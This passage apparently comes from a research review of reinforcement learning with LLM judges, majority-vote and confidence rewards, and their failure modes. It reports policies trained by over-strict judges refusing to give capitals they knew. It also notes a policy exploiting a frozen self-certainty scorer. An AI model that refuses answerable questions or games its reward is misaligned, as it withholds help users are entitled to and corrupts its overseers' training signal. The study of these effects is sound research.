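At their default settings, most of the judges accepted so many answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers, those it rated at least 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

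The PopQA training set contained 12 questions about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The team then tested the policy on 270 former states that were not in the training set. Before training, Llama could name 187 of their capitals. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187, while it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

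To show that the twelve verdicts caused this, the team replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of another judge's rejections, then edited by hand only the verdicts on those twelve answers.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Llama refuses, of the capitals it knew | Qwen refuses, of the capitals it knew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
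| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the two behind Llama's 31% were 9% and 54%. The effect was clearer with a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Rejecting all twelve answers instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, with three runs each. In both cases, Llama abstained on less than a tenth of the ordinary test questions, so its overall abstention rate did not reveal the refusals.

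The policy can't avoid these false negatives by rewording its answers, as it did in the arithmetic experiments, because the error depends on the question and the judge rejects "Rome" however it is phrased. If the policy answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer gets −0.38. The policy would have much less incentive to stop answering this category of question if the task gave no reward for abstaining.

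The policy also treated former and present-day states more differently than the judge that trained it did. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The trained policy's refusal rates were 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

A jury of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges made many of the same errors. At the same strictness, their majority vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. After training with this jury, Qwen refused to give 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 95%. A looser jury would have rejected only 2 to 4 answers, but the team didn't train with it.

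Some of the damage comes from strictness alone. The team added random rejections to the answer key until the policies trained with it abstained as often as the judges' policies. The answer-key policies then refused 19% (Qwen) and 50% (Llama) of the questions about capitals. Across all new questions, they refused slightly more questions they knew the answer to than the judges' policies did, at 26.6 per hundred against 25.5. Compared with random rejections, the judges concentrated unnecessary refusals in certain kinds of question without increasing their number, which only a breakdown by category would reveal.

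Answer keys can cause similar harm. The NQ-open key, which compares text with short reference answers, rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate check counted as right, and these errors fell on every kind of question. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions and finished slightly below its untrained score, while four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training, so they had also lost knowledge.

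Yue and Vance's finding about categories covers only short factual questions. They tested policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a KL penalty that kept the policies close to their starting point. (Smaller policies showed the same effect more weakly.) On open-ended requests, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance couldn't test whether such a bias would spread.

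### A policy that grades itself

If an external grader contributes little knowledge and some harmful biases, a policy could perhaps be trained without one. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method requires no labels and 24,000 short answers before training, whereas a judge would grade up to 30,720 answers in every run.

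Across six combinations of policy and question set, this vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key on new questions, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The policies refused to answer on only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

The vote did 3.4 points worse for Qwen on TriviaQA. Qwen was overconfident there, and its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Raising the cutoff from 20 to 27 closed the gap. But finding the right cutoff requires labelled questions, and estimates based on 100 of them ranged from 15 to 31.

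Matching the answer key is also less impressive than it sounds, because the key wrongly rejected so many correct answers. Averaged over the six combinations, the policy's own vote raised the score by 3.2 points over the untrained policy, while Sonnet, the expensive judge, raised it by 5.2, about 60% more. Concluding that no knowledge is needed would therefore be too strong, even for trivia.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

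Yue and Vance fixed the vote before training. Most methods of this kind take a new vote at every step and reward each response that gives the most common answer in its group:

$$r(x, y_i) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1, \dots, y_N)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{ans}(y_i)$ is the final answer in response $y_i$, and $\mathrm{maj}$ is the most common answer among the $N$ responses. Zuo and colleagues used this reward in TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a policy on the test questions without showing it the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model may have seen those problems before.

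*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method also raised other models' average accuracy on four mathematics tests, from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when it picks a wrong answer. Suppose eight responses are all wrong, two of them end in 12, and the other six end in six different numbers. The vote wrongly rewards the two responses that end in 12, but it correctly gives the other six a reward of 0. At the start of one TTRL run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, fewer rewards are correct as the policy's answers converge, because more responses match the wrong answer.

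Other methods reward confidence directly and don't need a final answer to compare. Self-certainty measures how far the policy's predictions are from treating all next tokens as equally likely:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $U$ gives every token the same probability, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The reward is high when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each point.

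### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Both rewards favor whatever the policy already tends to do. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this sharpening. If a share $p$ of responses gives the majority answer, and the KL penalty relative to the current policy has strength $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty gives that answer with probability

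$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three complete rounds raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, though a real training step goes only part of the way. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. When the team used a related confidence reward to train a small policy on 25 problems, one at a time, the policy's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

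On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority voting at first worked about as well as training with the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable of the many learning setups tested collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. They also cite a majority-vote run by Ye, Zhang and colleagues in which the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

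Some confidence rewards fail in more obvious ways. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy, meaning low uncertainty about the next token, led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

#### Why more problems make it worse

He and colleagues found that, with training fixed at 600 steps, majority voting was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. This is surprising, since more data usually makes training safer.

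Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. With more problems, each one comes up less often, so the policy's answers to it stay undecided for longer. Meanwhile, a parameter that pushes all answers in the same direction, such as toward a favorite number, receives a signal from every problem. If that shared push grows large enough before the individual answers settle, it drags them all with it. In a simplified model, this happens above a critical number of problems:

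$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, $\delta$ is the size of the random push that starts the process, and $G$ is smaller when the policy starts out more confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This makes the mechanism plausible, but developers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are too many for a full-size model.

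Training on small sets is safer, but improvement after it doesn't show that the majority votes were right. He et al. trained a policy on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on other mathematics tests still rose. As with random rewards, some of the gain must come from something other than correct labels.

#### Losses behind a rising average

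A policy can get worse at many problems even when its overall accuracy doesn't fall. Lin and colleagues compared accuracy on each problem before and after TTRL, across three models and two mathematics tests. Training lowered accuracy on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% were problems that the policies couldn't solve before but learned to solve. Most of the improvement came from answering more consistently on problems they could already solve.

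The contrast was starkest for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, where average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though 53.8% of the problems degraded and the policy newly learned only 0.2%. The average can rise if other problems gain more than these lose, and the count of degraded problems doesn't show how large each loss was. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the degradation. Only 0.8% of the problems degraded for Qwen3-4B on the same test, probably because its majority answers were usually right from the start.

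#### Why the fixed vote held up

None of Yue and Vance's 18 runs with a cutoff of 20 votes collapsed, even though each had 750 training questions. The runs lasted only 120 steps and used a strong KL penalty, so longer runs might still collapse. The design also helps prevent collapse, because the majority answer can't change as the policy drifts and the reward doesn't force a choice where the votes are split.

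Freezing other self-generated rewards may not work as well. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy began to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy worked for all 150 steps. A fixed confidence scorer can give high scores to many kinds of useless text, whereas a fixed answer key accepts only one answer per question.

### Keeping the answer key but not the grader

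A developer who has reference answers can drop the grader without relying on votes. VeriFree, by Zhou and colleagues, lets the policy write its reasoning $z$ and then calculates the probability that the policy would follow it with the reference answer $a^*$. That probability is the reward. If only one wording of the answer is correct, it equals the average reward from an exact-match rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]\big] = \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

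If the reference answer has a probability of 0.3 after a given line of reasoning, a rule-based check gives a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which removes some noise. VeriFree can also give different rewards to eight failed attempts, because one line of reasoning may make the reference answer more likely than another. An opener such as "Thought Process:" doesn't raise the reward unless it makes the reference answer more likely.

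Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long reference answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and changing one of them to 0.01 lowers it to 0.004. RLPR, by Yu and colleagues, uses the average token probability instead, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

On general questions with human labels, RLPR's reward had a ROC-AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule. A ROC-AUC of 0.90 means that the reward scored a random good response above a random bad one about 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, also warn that the same method gets different scores in different papers because the final graders differ. Accuracy gains from these methods are therefore hard to compare across papers.

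The main weakness is that a policy that reliably reaches the right answer still earns a low reward if it would write "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Adding equivalent answers to the key helped VeriFree only slightly. The problem would be much worse for an essay, where the reference is one of many good responses.

### How much outside checking is enough

If reference answers are expensive, a developer can buy only some of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Training with majority votes collapsed again, but stayed stable when they removed the questions whose majority answer was wrong.

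They then paid for true labels on a limited share of the questions and used majority votes for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, labels for 20% of the questions prevented collapse when the team chose them well, but not when it chose them at random. The best choices were the questions where the true label would change the update most:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Here $A$ is the list of a group's advantages under the true label and $\tilde{A}$ is the list under the majority label. Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If two of the other three are correct, $s$ is about 5.3, because the true label would reward responses that the majority label penalizes. If none is correct, $s$ is about 2.8, and the true label stops the harmful update but gives the policy no training signal.

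Calculating $s$ requires the answer that the developer hasn't bought yet. Wang and colleagues therefore use the labels bought so far to train small classifiers that predict which majority answers are wrong and how much a correction would change. The method keeps the questions that look reliable, buys labels for the most valuable of the others, and drops the rest. With a 20% budget, it improved on TTRL across several model families and sizes and came much closer to training with every label. For a set of 17,000 questions, that budget still requires about 3,400 labels. Some of the stability probably comes from dropping unreliable questions.

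A program can check answers in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, which tries to prove the majority answer in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. It checks one answer per question, which takes far fewer checks than grading every response. Across nine benchmarks, JURY-RL worked about as well as training with the true answers, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison. The method first has to translate the answer into a formal statement, and if the translation is bad, a correct proof doesn't show that the answer is right. About 15% of the answers that passed were wrong.

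Even an inaccurate external check can help if its verdicts aren't final. Liao and colleagues used a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in a majority vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse. Extra weight can tip a close vote toward the right answer without discarding correct answers that the tool rejected.

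The policy can sometimes grade its own answers. In a puzzle that asks for a calculation reaching a target number, finding the calculation is much harder than verifying it. When He et al. had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own solutions to this puzzle, its success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, with no sign of the collapse they saw with majority voting.

All of these checks depend on an answer that a program can compare, prove or calculate. Essays have no majority answer to count and no statement to prove. Self-certainty can still score them, but it measures how predictable the text is to the policy, which is a poor guide to its quality. An LLM judge is therefore hardest to replace on tasks like essay writing, where developers need it most.
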